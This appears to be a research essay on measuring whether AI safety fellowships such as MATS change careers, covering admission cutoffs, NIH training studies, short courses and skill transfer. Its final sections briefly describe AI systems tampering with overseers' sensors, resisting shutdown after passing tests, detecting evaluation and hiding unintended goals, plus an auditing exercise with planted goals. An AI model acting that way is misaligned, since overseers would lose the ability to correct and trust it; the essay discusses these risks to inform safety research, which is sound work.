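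She also noticed that the best-funded organisations tended to share the fewest details, while AI Safety Camp, which had a small budget, was the only one to commission an outside assessment and publish it in full. Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that this was a selection effect, because the camp had needed an assessment after its fundraising largely failed, and richer programmes had less reason to commission one. He added that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS's impact in detail several times but had never published the results. Those investigations may well have been good enough to justify the grants, but other funders can't check them, and applicants can't use them to choose between programmes.

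ML4Good, which runs short AI safety bootcamps and was not among the 17, quickly responded to the audit by publishing an assessment that it had previously used only in a funding application. The assessment includes a survey response rate, an adjustment for people who did not reply, a full cost per outcome, and caveats. ML4Good chose its outcome measures before surveying alumni, though not before the bootcamps. It has no comparison group yet, but plans to follow up rejected applicants from its next cohort.

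### How well programmes can pick

There is good evidence that admissions staff can't rank applicants perfectly. This matters because under a perfect ranking, every rejected applicant would be less promising than every accepted one, and none would make a fair comparison.

LawrenceC's *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy*, a post from early 2023, includes an anonymous senior researcher's ratings of 60 junior people who were already motivated by AI safety. The researcher had met them before 2021 and rated, on a ten-point scale, how promising each had seemed at the time and how promising each seemed now. On average the ratings had risen by only 0.05 points, so the first impressions were neither too harsh nor too generous overall. But the standard deviation of the changes was 1.37 points, which is large when most of the ratings lay between 5 and 8. The two people who now looked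 best had first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average".

The exercise is informal, and the researcher reconstructed the first ratings from memory, already knowing how the careers had turned out, which probably made the first impressions look more accurate than they were. But each impression came from a single meeting, and a fellowship with months of tests and interviews should be able to judge applicants more accurately.

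MATS analysed its own admissions in *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, which compared the information in fellows' applications with the ratings mentors gave them during the programme. The applications accounted for 8 per cent of the variation in ratings in one cohort, 34 per cent in the next and 26 per cent in the one after that. These percentages are rough because each cohort supplied only 55 to 67 fellows. MATS concluded that applications might identify people unlikely to succeed, but that ranking within the top fifth was "largely guesswork".

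MATS (2026) found in three cohorts that applicants with higher scores on CodeSignal, a standard coding test, were more likely to be admitted, but that among those admitted, scores had almost no relation to mentors' ratings. Part of the reason may be that nearly everyone admitted had done well on the test. If the programme had admitted people with very low scores, the test might have predicted their difficulties.

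Selection can still be useful. MATS received about 2,200 applications for summer 2026 and made about 120 offers. The average fellow is surely stronger than the average applicant, and this selection effect could be very large, but it is probably small between the last person admitted and the first person rejected.

### Comparing applicants on either side of the cutoff

Thomas-Walters proposes to use this fact in a regression discontinuity, a method that researchers in other fields have applied to early-career grants and to a start-up accelerator. For a fellowship it would work as follows.

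1. Choose the outcome before looking at any data. Thomas-Walters suggests full-time work on AI safety 18 months after the admission decision, with publications as a secondary measure.
2. Collect the scores that the programme gave its applicants, and find the cutoff for admission.
3. Find out what happened to the applicants on both sides. LinkedIn profiles and conference proceedings contain most of this information, so nobody has to answer a survey.
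4. Plot the outcome against the score, and fit one line to the applicants just below the cutoff and another to those just above it. The vertical gap between the lines at the cutoff is the estimate of the training effect.

In symbols, if S is the score and c the cutoff, the estimate is

τ = lim(s↓c) E[Y | S = s] − lim(s↑c) E[Y | S = s]

that is, the success rate as the score approaches the cutoff from above, minus the rate as it approaches from below. Suppose that the cutoff is 70, that the line for rejected applicants reaches 55 per cent there, and that the line for fellows starts at 68 per cent. The estimated training effect is 13 points. The selection effect drops out because someone with a score of 70.1 should be no more promising than someone with 69.9. Better applicants do better in general, but their prospects should improve smoothly with the score, and a sudden jump at exactly 70 needs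 another explanation.

The method requires that the score decides who gets in. If a reviewer who likes an applicant can raise a 69 to a 70, the group just above the cutoff will include people whom reviewers favoured, and the comparison will again reflect some of the selection effect. The score doesn't have to be accurate, because if it contains a lot of luck, applicants near the cutoff are even more alike.

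A representative of ML4Good objected that its cutoff isn't arbitrary, because the bootcamp sets a fixed standard and admits however many applicants meet it. The method works for any cutoff, including a fixed standard, as long as the score alone decides who is admitted. The representative also expected little difference between the 15th and 16th candidates.

### Sample size and other difficulties

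The main obstacle is that too few people are near the cutoff. Suppose a programme compares its ten weakest fellows with the ten strongest applicants it turned down, and finds that 60 per cent of the fellows and 40 per cent of the others are in the field. The 95 per cent confidence interval for that 20-point gap runs from about −23 to +63 points, so the result would be consistent with a programme that does harm. A simple comparison needs a little under 100 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a true effect of 20 points, and nearly 400 in each to detect one of 10 points. Regression discontinuity needs even more people, because it has to estimate the slopes of the lines as well as the gap between them.

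A small study that finds no clear effect therefore shows very little, but funders may read it as proof that a fellowship doesn't work. Thomas-Walters suggests pooling applicants from several programmes and measuring each applicant's score as the distance from their programme's cutoff. Funders could learn from the pooled estimate whether fellowships of this kind change careers, but not which fellowship does it best. If there are too few applicants even for that, she would compare fellows with applicants who scored just below the cutoff and accept that some selection effect remains.

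MATS is now large enough that studying it alone could be informative, but its admissions don't fit the method neatly. MATS calculates a composite score for each applicant in the empirical track and sends roughly the top 600 to mentors, who rank the people they want. MATS's *How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* divides those applicants into tenths by score. Mentors ranked 19 per cent of the lowest tenth, 2 per cent of the fourth-lowest, 28 per cent of the fifth and 38 per cent of the highest. There is no score at which the chance of admission jumps from low to high.

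The score decides which applicants reach the mentors, so an evaluator could compare applicants just above and just below the cutoff for that stage. But passing the cutoff gives a borderline applicant at best about a one-in-five chance of a place. A training effect of 15 percentage points would therefore produce a difference of at most about 3 points between the two groups, and detecting that would take more than 4,000 people in each.

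The mentors' lists look more promising. MATS put about 63 people on its waiting list for summer 2026. They had passed every earlier stage, and a mentor had wanted to work with them. If MATS compared them with the roughly 60 admitted fellows whom mentors had ranked lowest, the margin of error would be about 17 percentage points either way. A single cohort would be enough to detect a large effect, and combining several cohorts would make smaller effects detectable. MATS would need to analyze anyone later admitted from the waiting list separately.

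Also, some near-miss applicants later do a fellowship. About 26 per cent of that summer's applicants had applied to MATS before, according to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, and other near-miss applicants will have gone to Astra or LASR Labs. Comparing fellows with near-miss applicants will therefore show a smaller effect than comparing them with people who did no fellowship, but it may be the comparison a funder needs when deciding whether to expand MATS.

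Rejection can also do harm, which biases the estimate in the opposite direction. LawrenceC had spoken to a few people who gave up on AI safety after MATS or a Redwood Research programme rejected them. Including such people in a near-miss study would make the fellowship look more effective than it is, because they might still be in the field if the programme had never existed.

A programme could analyse its own outcomes privately and publish the results only if it liked them. Participants in the discussion of the audit recommended publicly registering the outcome and method first, and having someone who doesn't know who was admitted classify the careers. Past applicants gave their data for an admissions decision, so Thomas-Walters says that programmes would need either fresh consent or a documented legal justification to study their later lives, and should add a consent box to future application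 forms. Kairos is building a shared, consent-based database of participants and applicants, which it hopes will eventually help track the impact of programmes.

### Whether the best fellows matter most

A near-miss study measures the effect on people who only just got in, and several commenters thought these were the wrong people to study. The ML4Good representative said a bootcamp of 15 is mostly run for its three best participants, who may achieve more than the other 12 combined. Near-miss applicants resemble the 15th participant, and no rejected applicant resembles the best participants.

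Thomas-Walters answered that the best participants are also the most likely to succeed without help. They achieve a lot, but the programme may contribute little to that, and its effect may be greatest on those who were only just admitted. She agreed that a near-miss study doesn't estimate the average effect on the whole cohort. It can help a funder decide whether to expand a programme from 60 places to 70, but it is less useful for deciding whether the programme should exist.

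Her answer is plausible for the chance of entering the field, which can't rise much for someone who is already nearly certain to enter it. It is less convincing for the value of a person's work. Suppose a star would contribute 100 units over a career and a marginal fellow 10. A programme that improves the star's work by 5 per cent adds 5 units, while one that improves the marginal fellow's by 20 per cent adds only 2. A study that records only whether people have jobs in AI safety would not measure either gain.

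How much this matters depends on whether programmes can tell in advance who their stars will be. The ML4Good representative couldn't recall anyone from the bottom tenth of an intake ending up in the top tenth. By contrast, the senior researcher's two best people had made unremarkable first impressions. If future stars are often hard to recognise, some will be just above the cutoff and some just below it, and a large enough study would include them.

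### Speeding people up

Kidd's main reply to the audit was that MATS aims to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, not only to get people hired who otherwise wouldn't be, so it deliberately picks the strongest applicants. He argued that they would presumably go elsewhere if they had a better option, since MATS pays less and carries less prestige than a job at a safety organisation.

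Fellows have looked at their alternatives and chosen MATS, which is a good reason to think they benefit from it. But the alternative could be a doctorate in machine learning, independent alignment research or another fellowship, and many of those routes also lead into the field. Their choice alone doesn't show how much sooner they enter the field through MATS.

Kidd supported the claim about speed by citing the 10 and 14 per cent of alumni who said that MATS had brought a publication forward. Thomas-Walters pointed out that a programme can measure speed directly by recording how long admitted and near-miss applicants take to find their first job in the field. Tracking both groups over several years could also help show whether the programme changed careers permanently or only brought them forward. Suppose that 70 per cent of fellows and 50 per cent of near-miss applicants are in the field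 after one year, and 75 and 73 per cent after four years. The programme would have changed few careers permanently but brought many forward. A single measurement at 18 months would not separate the two effects, and one at four years would miss nearly all of the benefit.

### Whether to choose fellows by lottery

The cleanest way to remove the selection effect is to admit people at random from a pool of suitable applicants. *Effective and scalable programs to facilitate labor market transitions for women* (Athey and Palikot, 2022) studied two oversubscribed programmes for women moving into technology that admitted applicants this way. A year later, employment among those admitted was 15 percentage points higher in one programme and 11 in the other than among those not admitted. One commenter on the audit urged MATS to try random admission for a single round.

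Kidd doubted that a trial would be worthwhile. He expects artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, within a few years, so he thinks every cohort matters. Even a slightly worse choice of fellows, in his view, could waste the best mentors' time. Mentors are volunteers who pick their own fellows, and MATS cannot make them accept anyone else. He regards mentors as the programme's main client, and strong mentors as much scarcer than strong fellows. The programme's most important results, such as new research organisations, also take 6 to 18 months to appear. He thought a trial might help to compare fellowships with other ways of spending money on AI safety, but many of those were already well funded.

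The point about mentors is the hardest to answer. They would not accept a lottery over the whole applicant pool, and it would probably lower the quality of the cohort. In a much narrower trial, a mentor with one place left could name two applicants they would be equally happy to supervise, and MATS could choose between them by coin toss. The expected loss would be small because applications reveal little about performance near the top. If 60 mentors did this, the margin of error would be about 18 points, similar to that of the waiting-list comparison, but there would be no suspicion that mentors had picked the stronger applicants.

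A lottery also raises a question of fairness to applicants, since a programme would sometimes turn away the person it liked best. A supporter of the lottery replied that it could be fairer than the present system if the programme openly admitted that its rankings were uncertain. The programme could also give those who lost the draw a certificate saying they had reached the final pool.

Kidd's point about urgency is a stronger argument against a lottery than against a retrospective study of past applicants. A retrospective study wouldn't change anyone's admission or take up mentors' time, and people who applied in 2023 have already had three years to build careers. Kidd said MATS was working on a new analysis of its impact and asked what data would be useful. The most useful addition would be the outcomes of the applicants it narrowly rejected.

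### Screening as a service to employers

Even if these studies found no training effect on careers, a fellowship might still help the field by showing employers whom to hire. One commenter on the audit argued that what looks like a selection effect for participants can be a benefit for employers, because the programme saves them the work of identifying good candidates. Thomas-Walters agreed and suggested asking hiring managers what they would have spent to find the same person.

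The evidence on noisy applications strengthens this argument. If CVs and coding tests are poor predictors of how someone will perform, an employer can learn a lot from a mentor who has watched that person work for 12 weeks. The 21 alumni who credited MATS with a mentor's reference may have benefited in this way.

But screening is a different justification for fellowships from the one their organisers usually make. The benefit goes to employers, who can hire better or more cheaply, and it would justify a programme only if the programme cost less than other ways of learning the same thing, such as a two-week paid work trial. Screening would also favour different projects, because a mentor can assess fellows' existing ability by setting them all a standard task and comparing the results, whereas training a fellow requires a project that exercises what that person can't yet do.

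## What researchers learn from projects, and whether it lasts

A research project can help a trainee build technical skill, research judgment, tacit knowledge of the field and contacts. These take very different amounts of time to develop, so a project long enough for one may be too short for another.

### What a project can teach

Technical execution means carrying out research competently, which includes writing code that works, setting up a fair comparison, and noticing when a surprising result comes from a bug. Trainees learn it by repeatedly guessing what will happen, running an experiment, and correcting the guess. With language models, this cycle often takes hours, so a full-time fellow who completes one every working day gets through about 60 in 12 weeks. Technical execution is fairly easy to measure. An evaluator could set trainees similar tasks before and after the project, then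 ask someone who doesn't know which work came first to score it.

Research judgment improves through the same kind of cycle, but the feedback is slower. A fellow may learn within a day whether a guess about an experiment was right, but may wait years to learn whether the problem was worth choosing. In a 12-week project, a fellow chooses a problem once, or not at all if the mentor supplies it.

Watching a mentor choose experiments can partly make up for this. If trainees write down which experiment they would run next before hearing the mentor's choice and reasons, they get a correction within minutes. But this teaches them to predict the mentor, which helps only if the mentor's judgment is good. To test judgment more directly, an evaluator could ask trainees to forecast the results of experiments that nobody has run, or to rank old project proposals whose outcomes they don't know.

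Tacit knowledge is knowledge people can use but struggle to put into words. In a research field it includes which published results insiders distrust, what reviewers are likely to object to, and when a failing project is worth another week. Trainees mostly pick it up by working beside people who have it, and those people need not be senior. Zeng, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Mentorship resources and citation-elite journal publication trajectories after training*, cite earlier research suggesting that postdoctoral researchers and older students in a lab may do more for doctoral students' skills than faculty mentoring does. A written test would miss most tacit knowledge, so an evaluator has to infer it from behaviour, such as how often trainees' first independent projects run into trouble that an experienced colleague would have foreseen.

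Contacts are easier to trace because papers list their authors. Zeng and colleagues analysed 239,931 pairs of mentors and trainees in the biosciences. Trainees who kept publishing with more of their old coauthors in the first three years after training went on to publish more papers in highly cited journals. People who intend to stay in research have more reason to keep up with old coauthors, so these continued ties may partly be a sign of commitment.

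Trainees who wrote a larger share of their early papers with their mentor did worse on the same measure after leaving, although they were more successful during training. This too is only a correlation, but it is a reason not to judge a project's training value by the paper it produces.

### The physicians who trained at the NIH

The best evidence that a period of research can shape a career comes from the NIH programme that Anthony Fauci attended. Azoulay and colleagues followed 3,075 physicians who applied between 1965 and 1975, of whom 1,929 attended and 1,146 did not. Attendees spent two or three years doing research under NIH investigators and could take evening courses in basic science. The organisers cared more about physicians learning how to do research than about the research itself. Christian Anfinsen, a Nobel laureate who worked at the NIH, thought it important that trainees choose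 their own problems instead of working on their supervisors' projects.

Many of them applied because of the Vietnam War. In the late 1960s the military was drafting about 6,000 of the 9,000 doctors who graduated each year. Doctors who joined the programme served as officers in the US Public Health Service, which counted as military service. Fauci later said, "I came down to the NIH because I didn't have any choice." The draft brought in doctors who might never have considered a research career. But it did not determine which applicants were accepted, so the programme was not a natural experiment.

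Azoulay and colleagues could make their comparison because in 2015 an NIH archivist found boxes of index cards for people whom the NIH had interviewed and not taken. Historians had thought that the records of unsuccessful applicants no longer existed. Since everyone in the comparison group had been interviewed, they had all passed a first screen of transcripts and references. The final choice seems to have involved a good deal of chance. Donald Fredrickson, who sat on the selection committee, called the choice extremely difficult because very few applicants had done any research. Harold Varmus, who later won a Nobel Prize, thought he got in mainly because he had studied literature. His interviewer's wife, a poet, complained that her husband's colleagues seldom talked about books.

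| Outcome | Attended | Did not attend |
|---|---|---|
| First job after training in academia | 76% | 57% |
| First job after training in research | 69% | 46% |
| Papers over a career (average) | 77.7 | 37.2 |
| Patents over a career (average) | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| NIH grants to outside institutions over a career (average) | $11.3 million | $4.0 million |
| Nobel Prizes (total) | 7 | 0 |

These raw differences partly reflect selection. The physicians who attended were more likely to have a doctorate in science, earlier publications or a degree from a leading medical school. They had also applied to more of the NIH's institutes, 3.9 on average against 2.9, which may mean they were keener. Azoulay and colleagues adjusted for observable differences by constructing comparison groups that resembled the trainees. The trainees were still more likely to enter academic medicine and less likely to move into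 purely clinical work later, and they still published and won grants at a much higher rate. Such adjustments cannot account for qualities missing from the records, such as the curiosity an applicant showed in an interview, and interviewers were presumably looking for those qualities.

Much of the extra output may come from more people entering research. Suppose, as a crude simplification, that only physicians whose first job was in research ever published. Among these physicians, those who had attended would average about 113 papers each and those who had not would average 81, a ratio of 1.4 instead of 2.1. On that assumption, roughly half of the proportional gap comes from career choice and the rest from greater output within research careers. This matters for alignment fellowships because most of their applicants already want to do alignment research, so they have fewer careers to change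 than a programme whose applicants would otherwise have gone into private practice.

The effect on careers lasted for decades. The share of attendees working in research fell from 69 per cent in their first job to 52 per cent in their last, but the gap between attendees and other applicants did not close.

The NIH had built its laboratories next to its wards, and physicians there learnt to take a question from a patient to the laboratory and bring the answer back, an approach now called translational research. Azoulay and colleagues also found that trainees kept working this way after they left, and that it became a model for training others as they rose to senior posts. Patents cited the average trainee's papers 72 times, compared with 23 times for the other applicants. Azoulay and colleagues kept the conclusion about research style in the version they published in 2021. Their finding is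 unusually good evidence that people can retain tacit knowledge from an early research post, although a style that lasts is not necessarily better.

Several features of the NIH make the result hard to apply elsewhere. It was one of the strongest biomedical research centres in the world, with plentiful money and few teaching duties. The draft had also brought it exceptionally able young doctors, who taught one another and stayed in touch. The data don't show how much of the effect came from the mentors, the peers, the time or the name on the CV. On the other hand, many of the physicians in the comparison group got good research training at other medical centres, so a comparison with physicians who had no research training might have shown a larger effect.

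### Careers can diverge without a difference in output

A prestigious award can help a career even if the winner's research doesn't improve. In *The Matthew effect in science funding*, Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018) studied a Dutch grant of €250,000 for people who had recently finished a doctorate. The funder ranked applicants by score and funded everyone above a cutoff, so Bol and colleagues could compare applicants just above it with those just below.

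Twenty-six per cent of the narrow winners later won a particular mid-career grant, compared with 10 per cent of the narrow losers. Over eight years, the winners received about €180,000 more in funding, not counting the first grant. Ten to sixteen years after applying, 28 per cent of the winners were full professors, compared with 19 per cent of the losers. But Bol and colleagues found no jump at the funding cutoff in publications, citations or the h-index, which combines the two.

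Part of the explanation is that losing discouraged people from applying for another grant. Only 40 per cent of the narrow losers applied for the mid-career grant, compared with 59 per cent of the narrow winners, though the losers were no more likely to have left academia or moved abroad. The losers who did apply also won less often, about 25 per cent of the time against 44 per cent. Reviewers may have been impressed by the earlier award, or the winners may have had more time to write a good proposal.

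The Dutch gap may be unusually large. Traag, Brady and colleagues (2025) repeated the analysis with 14 funding programmes run by six funders in Europe and North America. Among applicants close to the funding cutoff, 20 per cent of those who got early funding won later funding, compared with 18 per cent of those who didn't. The team attributed the difference mainly to funded researchers applying again more often, and found that early funding had no clear effect on how often other researchers cited the applicants' later work.

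A grant buys time and equipment but does not supply a mentor, so these results provide little evidence about whether mentored projects teach people anything. They do show that jobs, grants and promotions are poor measures of learning. If the Dutch funder had run a fellowship and published only its alumni's later jobs, the fellowship would have looked like excellent training. The NIH evidence is stronger because it includes output as well as jobs, and because prestige would not explain why trainees kept a particular style of research. Even so, some of the NIH trainees' later grants may have come from the encouragement and reputation that the programme gave them.

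### Short courses for doctoral students

Researchers have found much less benefit from training that lasts days or weeks. Feldon, Jeong and colleagues (2017), in *Null effects of boot camps and short-format training for PhD students*, followed 294 students who began life science doctorates at 53 US institutions in 2014. Forty-eight of them had attended either a boot camp, which typically lasts two days to two weeks, or a summer bridge programme of four to eight weeks. Universities run these courses to give students an early start in research skills and introduce them to the academic community.

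Feldon and colleagues measured skill in a way that alignment programmes could copy. Students submitted a proposal or research report that they had written alone, once before the doctorate and again after one year and two years. Two raters with doctorates, who did not know who had written each piece, scored it on ten skills, including framing a testable hypothesis, designing an experiment and drawing conclusions that the data support. The researchers also counted publications and surveyed students about their confidence and sense of belonging.

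Feldon and colleagues made 115 comparisons between students who had attended a course and students who hadn't. Chance would produce about six significant differences at the usual 5 per cent level. They found two, or four when they adjusted for more of the students' characteristics, and all of them favoured the students who had not attended. None remained significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. They found no sign of a benefit even in data analysis, programming, experimental design and writing, the skills that the courses most often taught.

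This is good evidence against a large benefit, but not against a small one. With 48 participants, the researchers were likely to detect an advantage in a given skill only if it was nearly half a standard deviation, and correcting for 115 comparisons made detection harder. They could easily have missed a benefit that moved the average student from the 50th percentile to the 58th. Students also did not enter the courses at random. The researchers adjusted for undergraduate research experience and some demographic differences, but weaker students may still have been more likely to attend.

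Feldon and colleagues offer two explanations that are also relevant to longer programmes. One is that people learn more when practice is spread out. In an experiment they cite, students who took a statistics course over six months did better in tests than students who covered the same material in eight weeks. Learners often believe the opposite, because concentrated teaching feels more effective. This could explain why participants praise boot camps that do them little measurable good. It is also a reason for caution about the reports of MATS alumni, who most often named greater skill as their main gain.

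The other explanation is that people need some research skills before they can improve much at others. In other research on graduate students, experimental design and data analysis improved little until students could use the literature to frame a question and come up with a testable hypothesis. If the same is true in alignment, a fellow who has never framed a question may get less from a project that consists mostly of running the mentor's experiments than a fellow who arrives with research experience.

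### The Carpentries' reply

The Carpentries, a volunteer organisation that teaches researchers programming and data skills in two-day workshops, responded a few months later. Word (2017), in *When Do Workshops Work?*, accepted that spreading a course over time is better when possible. But instructors are often scarce and working researchers often can't attend for a whole term, so the alternative to a short course may be no course.

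Word's first objection was that the 48 participants had attended an unknown number of programmes. If some taught grant writing and others statistics, a real gain among a dozen students could fail to show up in the average for all 48. This is a fair point, but it would be more persuasive if the average had favoured the courses at least slightly.

A better objection is that every student in the comparison then spent one or two years in a doctoral programme that may have taught the same things. A boot camp could have given its participants a head start that the others made up by the end of the first year. Word concluded that the result is weak evidence about short courses that aren't followed by similar training. Two years may also be too short for doctoral students to have written much of substance in their subject.

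Word also presented The Carpentries' own long-term survey of 530 workshop attendees. Of these, 77 per cent said they were more confident with the tools, and 54 per cent said they had made their analyses more reproducible. As Word argued, people can report their confidence and daily habits more reliably than their skill. But the survey had no comparison group, and programming was spreading through the sciences at the time.

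Later evidence on short courses is consistent with an early advantage that may fade. *The Otolaryngology boot camp*, a review of short courses for trainee ear, nose and throat surgeons, concludes that the courses help for up to about six months and that it is uncertain whether the benefit lasts longer.

### Where a three-month fellowship falls

A 12-week fellowship is much closer in length to the boot camps than to the NIH programme. It is 50% longer than the longest bridge programme and about a ninth as long as the shortest usual stay at the NIH. Its content is closer to that of the NIH programme, because fellows spend most of their time on a real research problem under an experienced researcher. They also have to deal repeatedly with their own mistakes over the 12 weeks, which gives them some of the spaced practice that a two-day course lacks.

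None of these studies isolates the effect of time with a mentor. Weekly mentor meetings at MATS add up to at least 10 to 12 hours over the main phase. Physicians at the NIH worked in the same buildings as their supervisors for years, and Fredrickson recalled that he could find an expert on almost anything on campus. But more contact is not necessarily better. Anfinsen wanted trainees to choose their own problems, and Zeng and colleagues found that those who had published most with their mentors tended to do worse later. A mentor who is easy to reach but leaves decisions to the fellow may be best, though there is little evidence for this.

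Some benefits of research training may take less time to gain than others. The 2026 paper *How Does the Duration of an Undergraduate Research Training Program* compares undergraduates in a two-year research programme with those in an accelerated one-year version. Students in the longer programme had higher ratings for research skills and more publications and presentations. The two groups did not differ significantly in how many went on to graduate school, or in how strongly they saw themselves as researchers. The longer programme also gave students more time to finish papers, so the difference in publications may be a poor measure of ability. Still, the results would be consistent with people deciding on a research career fairly quickly but needing longer to become good at it.

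This makes gains in contacts and technical skill from alignment fellowships more plausible than a large gain in research judgment. Three months is enough time to meet future colleagues and run many experiments, but barely enough to choose a problem, find out it was a poor choice and choose a better one. The first week at LASR Labs gives trainees some practice in judging projects, but they won't find out for a long time whether their judgments were right.

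Technical skills may also be the first to lose their value. *An international consensus on effective, inclusive, and career-spanning short-format training* says that new technologies replace the skills that older graduates learnt. It reports that the number of papers mentioning machine learning in PubMed, a database of biomedical research, rose from 1,487 in 2012 to 30,684 in 2022. Tools change at least as fast in AI research, where refining sparse autoencoders was only briefly in fashion. By contrast, the NIH physicians were still using, decades later, what they had learnt about connecting patients and laboratories. Even a skill that lasts may not carry over to different and harder problems.

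How long the benefit lasts probably depends on what the fellow does next. If Word is right about the boot camps, a fellow who joins a strong research team may soon lose their lead over equally able colleagues who never did a fellowship, because those colleagues will learn the same things on the team. The fellowship would still have made the fellow useful sooner. The same 12 weeks could make a more lasting difference to someone who would otherwise have worked alone, with nobody to correct their mistakes.

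A MATS fellow who gets the full 12-month extension has about 15 months of mentored research, more than half of the NIH minimum. If judgment develops slowly, the extension may improve it more than the main phase does. MATS could test this with Feldon and colleagues' method, by asking fellows to write a short research proposal alone at the start, after three months and after a year, and having experts score the proposals without knowing who wrote them or when. Because the fellows who win extensions are probably the stronger ones, MATS would need to measure how much each fellow improved in each period.

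## Whether skills carry over from easy projects to hard alignment problems

A fellowship project has to be easy enough to finish in about 12 weeks, while the problems that most worry alignment researchers have resisted years of work. Practice on these projects helps with those problems only if skills learned on one kind of task carry over to another, which psychologists call "transfer".

### Near and far transfer

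In 1901 the psychologists Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth had people practise estimating the areas of rectangles and told them the true area after each guess. After one to two thousand guesses, people were much better at judging rectangles of that kind, but they had improved less at judging other shapes, and some had not improved at those at all. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice spreads only where two tasks have elements in common. Such an element can be a habit of thought, as when one participant seems to have noticed that they tended to guess too low and corrected for it on every shape.

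*Cognitive training*, by Gobet and Sala, defines near transfer as using skills in a closely related field, as when studying algebra helps with geometry. It defines far transfer as using them in a loosely related field, as when studying algebra helps with Chinese.

There is good evidence that practising one skill rarely improves distant ones (far transfer). *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, 2019) pooled 14 meta-analyses covering almost 22,000 people who had practised memory exercises, chess, music or video games, or served as controls. The memory exercises improved performance on other memory tasks (near transfer). Benefits for reasoning, language and other distant abilities averaged between 0.04 and 0.19 standard deviations, depending on the type of training. They fell to about zero when the team corrected for unpublished results and counted only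 studies whose control group had also done some activity. *Near and far transfer: Is music special?* disputes part of this. It reanalyses Sala and Gobet's data on music, finds a significant benefit, and attributes the earlier result partly to a failure to separate near from far transfer.

Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, had already objected to any single estimate for far transfer, because tasks can differ along many dimensions, of which they list nine. Three concern what a person has learnt, including whether it is a fixed procedure or a general principle, and whether the person has to recognise when to use it. The other six concern the setting: the subject, the place, the time elapsed, the purpose, whether people work alone or together, and the form of the task. The NIH physicians' research style transferred across decades, but they stayed in biomedical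 research.

None of this settles the matter for alignment, because nobody expects an interpretability project to raise a fellow's general intelligence, and an easy alignment project is much closer to a hard one than chess is to arithmetic. *Working memory training in typically developing children*, a meta-analysis by Sala and Gobet, is more useful here. They found that the gains from training were proportional to the similarity between the training task and the test. Sala and colleagues also point out that even experts tend to do worse when they move to a different part of their own field. A trainee's skills should therefore carry over more when the easy project has more in common with the hard problem.

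### What makes a project easy and a problem hard

A low-stakes safety project usually uses a small model, which a trainee can rerun in an afternoon, and a known method, so when something fails the trainee can suspect their own code first. It has a clear metric, such as accuracy on a test set, that quickly shows whether a change helped. No decision depends on the result, so a mistake won't lead anyone to release an unsafe model. Beginners learn quickly from such projects because mistakes are easy to find and have small consequences. A project can have only some of these features. For example, the Anthropic fellows who put 16 leading models in simulated companies were working with large models, but they could still count how often a model did something harmful.

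The hard problems often have no agreed formulation. In *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core*, Benson-Tilsen (2025) tells newcomers that no list of the important problems exists, and that they could read everything ever written on alignment without finding one.

Feedback can also be slow or absent. One much-discussed problem is how to get an AI system to report what it knows when its overseers can't check the answer. Wentworth (2024) explains in *The Field of AI Alignment* that if a system can tamper with the sensors its overseers rely on, the worst failures may produce normal readings. The overseers then see no error to learn from, so they can't improve the system by trial and error.

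The third difficulty is that the systems may be more capable than the people overseeing them. In *A central AI alignment problem*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) expects that at this point an AI system's abilities will suddenly extend far beyond the situations it trained on, but its good behaviour will not. A company might train a system to accept being switched off in many simulated settings, see it pass every test, and then find that it resists once it is much more capable. If Soares is right, experience with systems before that change is a poor guide to systems after it.

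### Which skills are likely to carry over

No study has measured transfer among alignment researchers. The estimates below are inferences from the idea that practice spreads through common elements.

| Skill | What easy projects and hard problems have in common | Likely transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Coding and experiment design | Similar tools and many of the same mistakes | High, where experiments are possible |
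| Reading evidence critically | The habit of looking for other explanations, though the likely explanations differ | Moderate |
| Choosing problems | Little if the mentor supplied the question, more if the trainee chose it | Low to moderate |
| Making progress without a metric | Very little | Low |

Reading evidence critically is similar to the habit of the participant who corrected for guessing too low. A trainee who has been fooled by a bug can learn to ask what else would produce the same result, which is useful in any experiment. But knowing which alternatives to suspect takes experience with the particular kind of system.

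Habits for choosing problems can work on easy projects but do harm on hard ones, an effect psychologists call negative transfer. Nanda's advice to move on after one or two weeks unless a project looks truly promising makes sense for a beginner with many tractable questions to choose from. But someone who followed it on a problem that normally yields nothing for the first six months would always give up. People usually correct for negative transfer as they gain experience in the new area, but that takes feedback, which is scarce on hard problems.

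### From a toy model to a frontier audit

A trainee might train a tiny network to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, then try to work out how the network does it. There are only 113 × 113, or 12,769, possible inputs, so the trainee can test an explanation on all of them. If deleting one part of the network causes exactly the errors that the explanation predicts, the explanation is probably right.

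Two years later, the same person joins a team auditing one of the most capable AI models before its release. The team wants to know whether the model has a goal that its developer did not intend. The auditor still records internal activity, deletes components, writes down predictions before running experiments, and distrusts an explanation that fits only the examples that suggested it. The code is harder to write because the model is much larger, but the auditor has a head start over someone who has never done this work.

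The rest of the job is less familiar. The auditor can test only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, and the model may detect that it is being tested. Researchers don't agree on what it means for a model to have a goal, so the team must decide what would count as finding one.

Suppose the auditor finds nothing. On the toy network, that would have meant a bug or a bad hypothesis, and a few more experiments could have shown which. In the audit, it could mean that the model has no hidden goal or that the tools missed one. If the chance of a hidden goal was 10 per cent beforehand and the tools detect half of such goals without false alarms, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 5 per cent. If they detect nine-tenths, it falls to about 1 per cent. The decision to release the model may depend on that detection rate, and the toy project gave the trainee no practice in estimating one.

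A mentor could add an exercise between easy projects and hard alignment problems. One group trains a medium-sized model, sometimes planting a hidden goal in it, and the trainee has to determine whether it has one. The trainee works without an established method or metric but learns the right answer at the end. After enough rounds, the trainee would have some idea of how often the tools miss a planted goal. Goals that arise by accident may be harder to find, so the detection rate for planted goals might overstate how often the tools would find accidental ones.

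### The case for practising on current models

Many empirical researchers think experiments on today's models are the best preparation available. They assume that dangerous future systems will resemble present ones in important ways, that people learn research through feedback, and that the alternatives provide less feedback.

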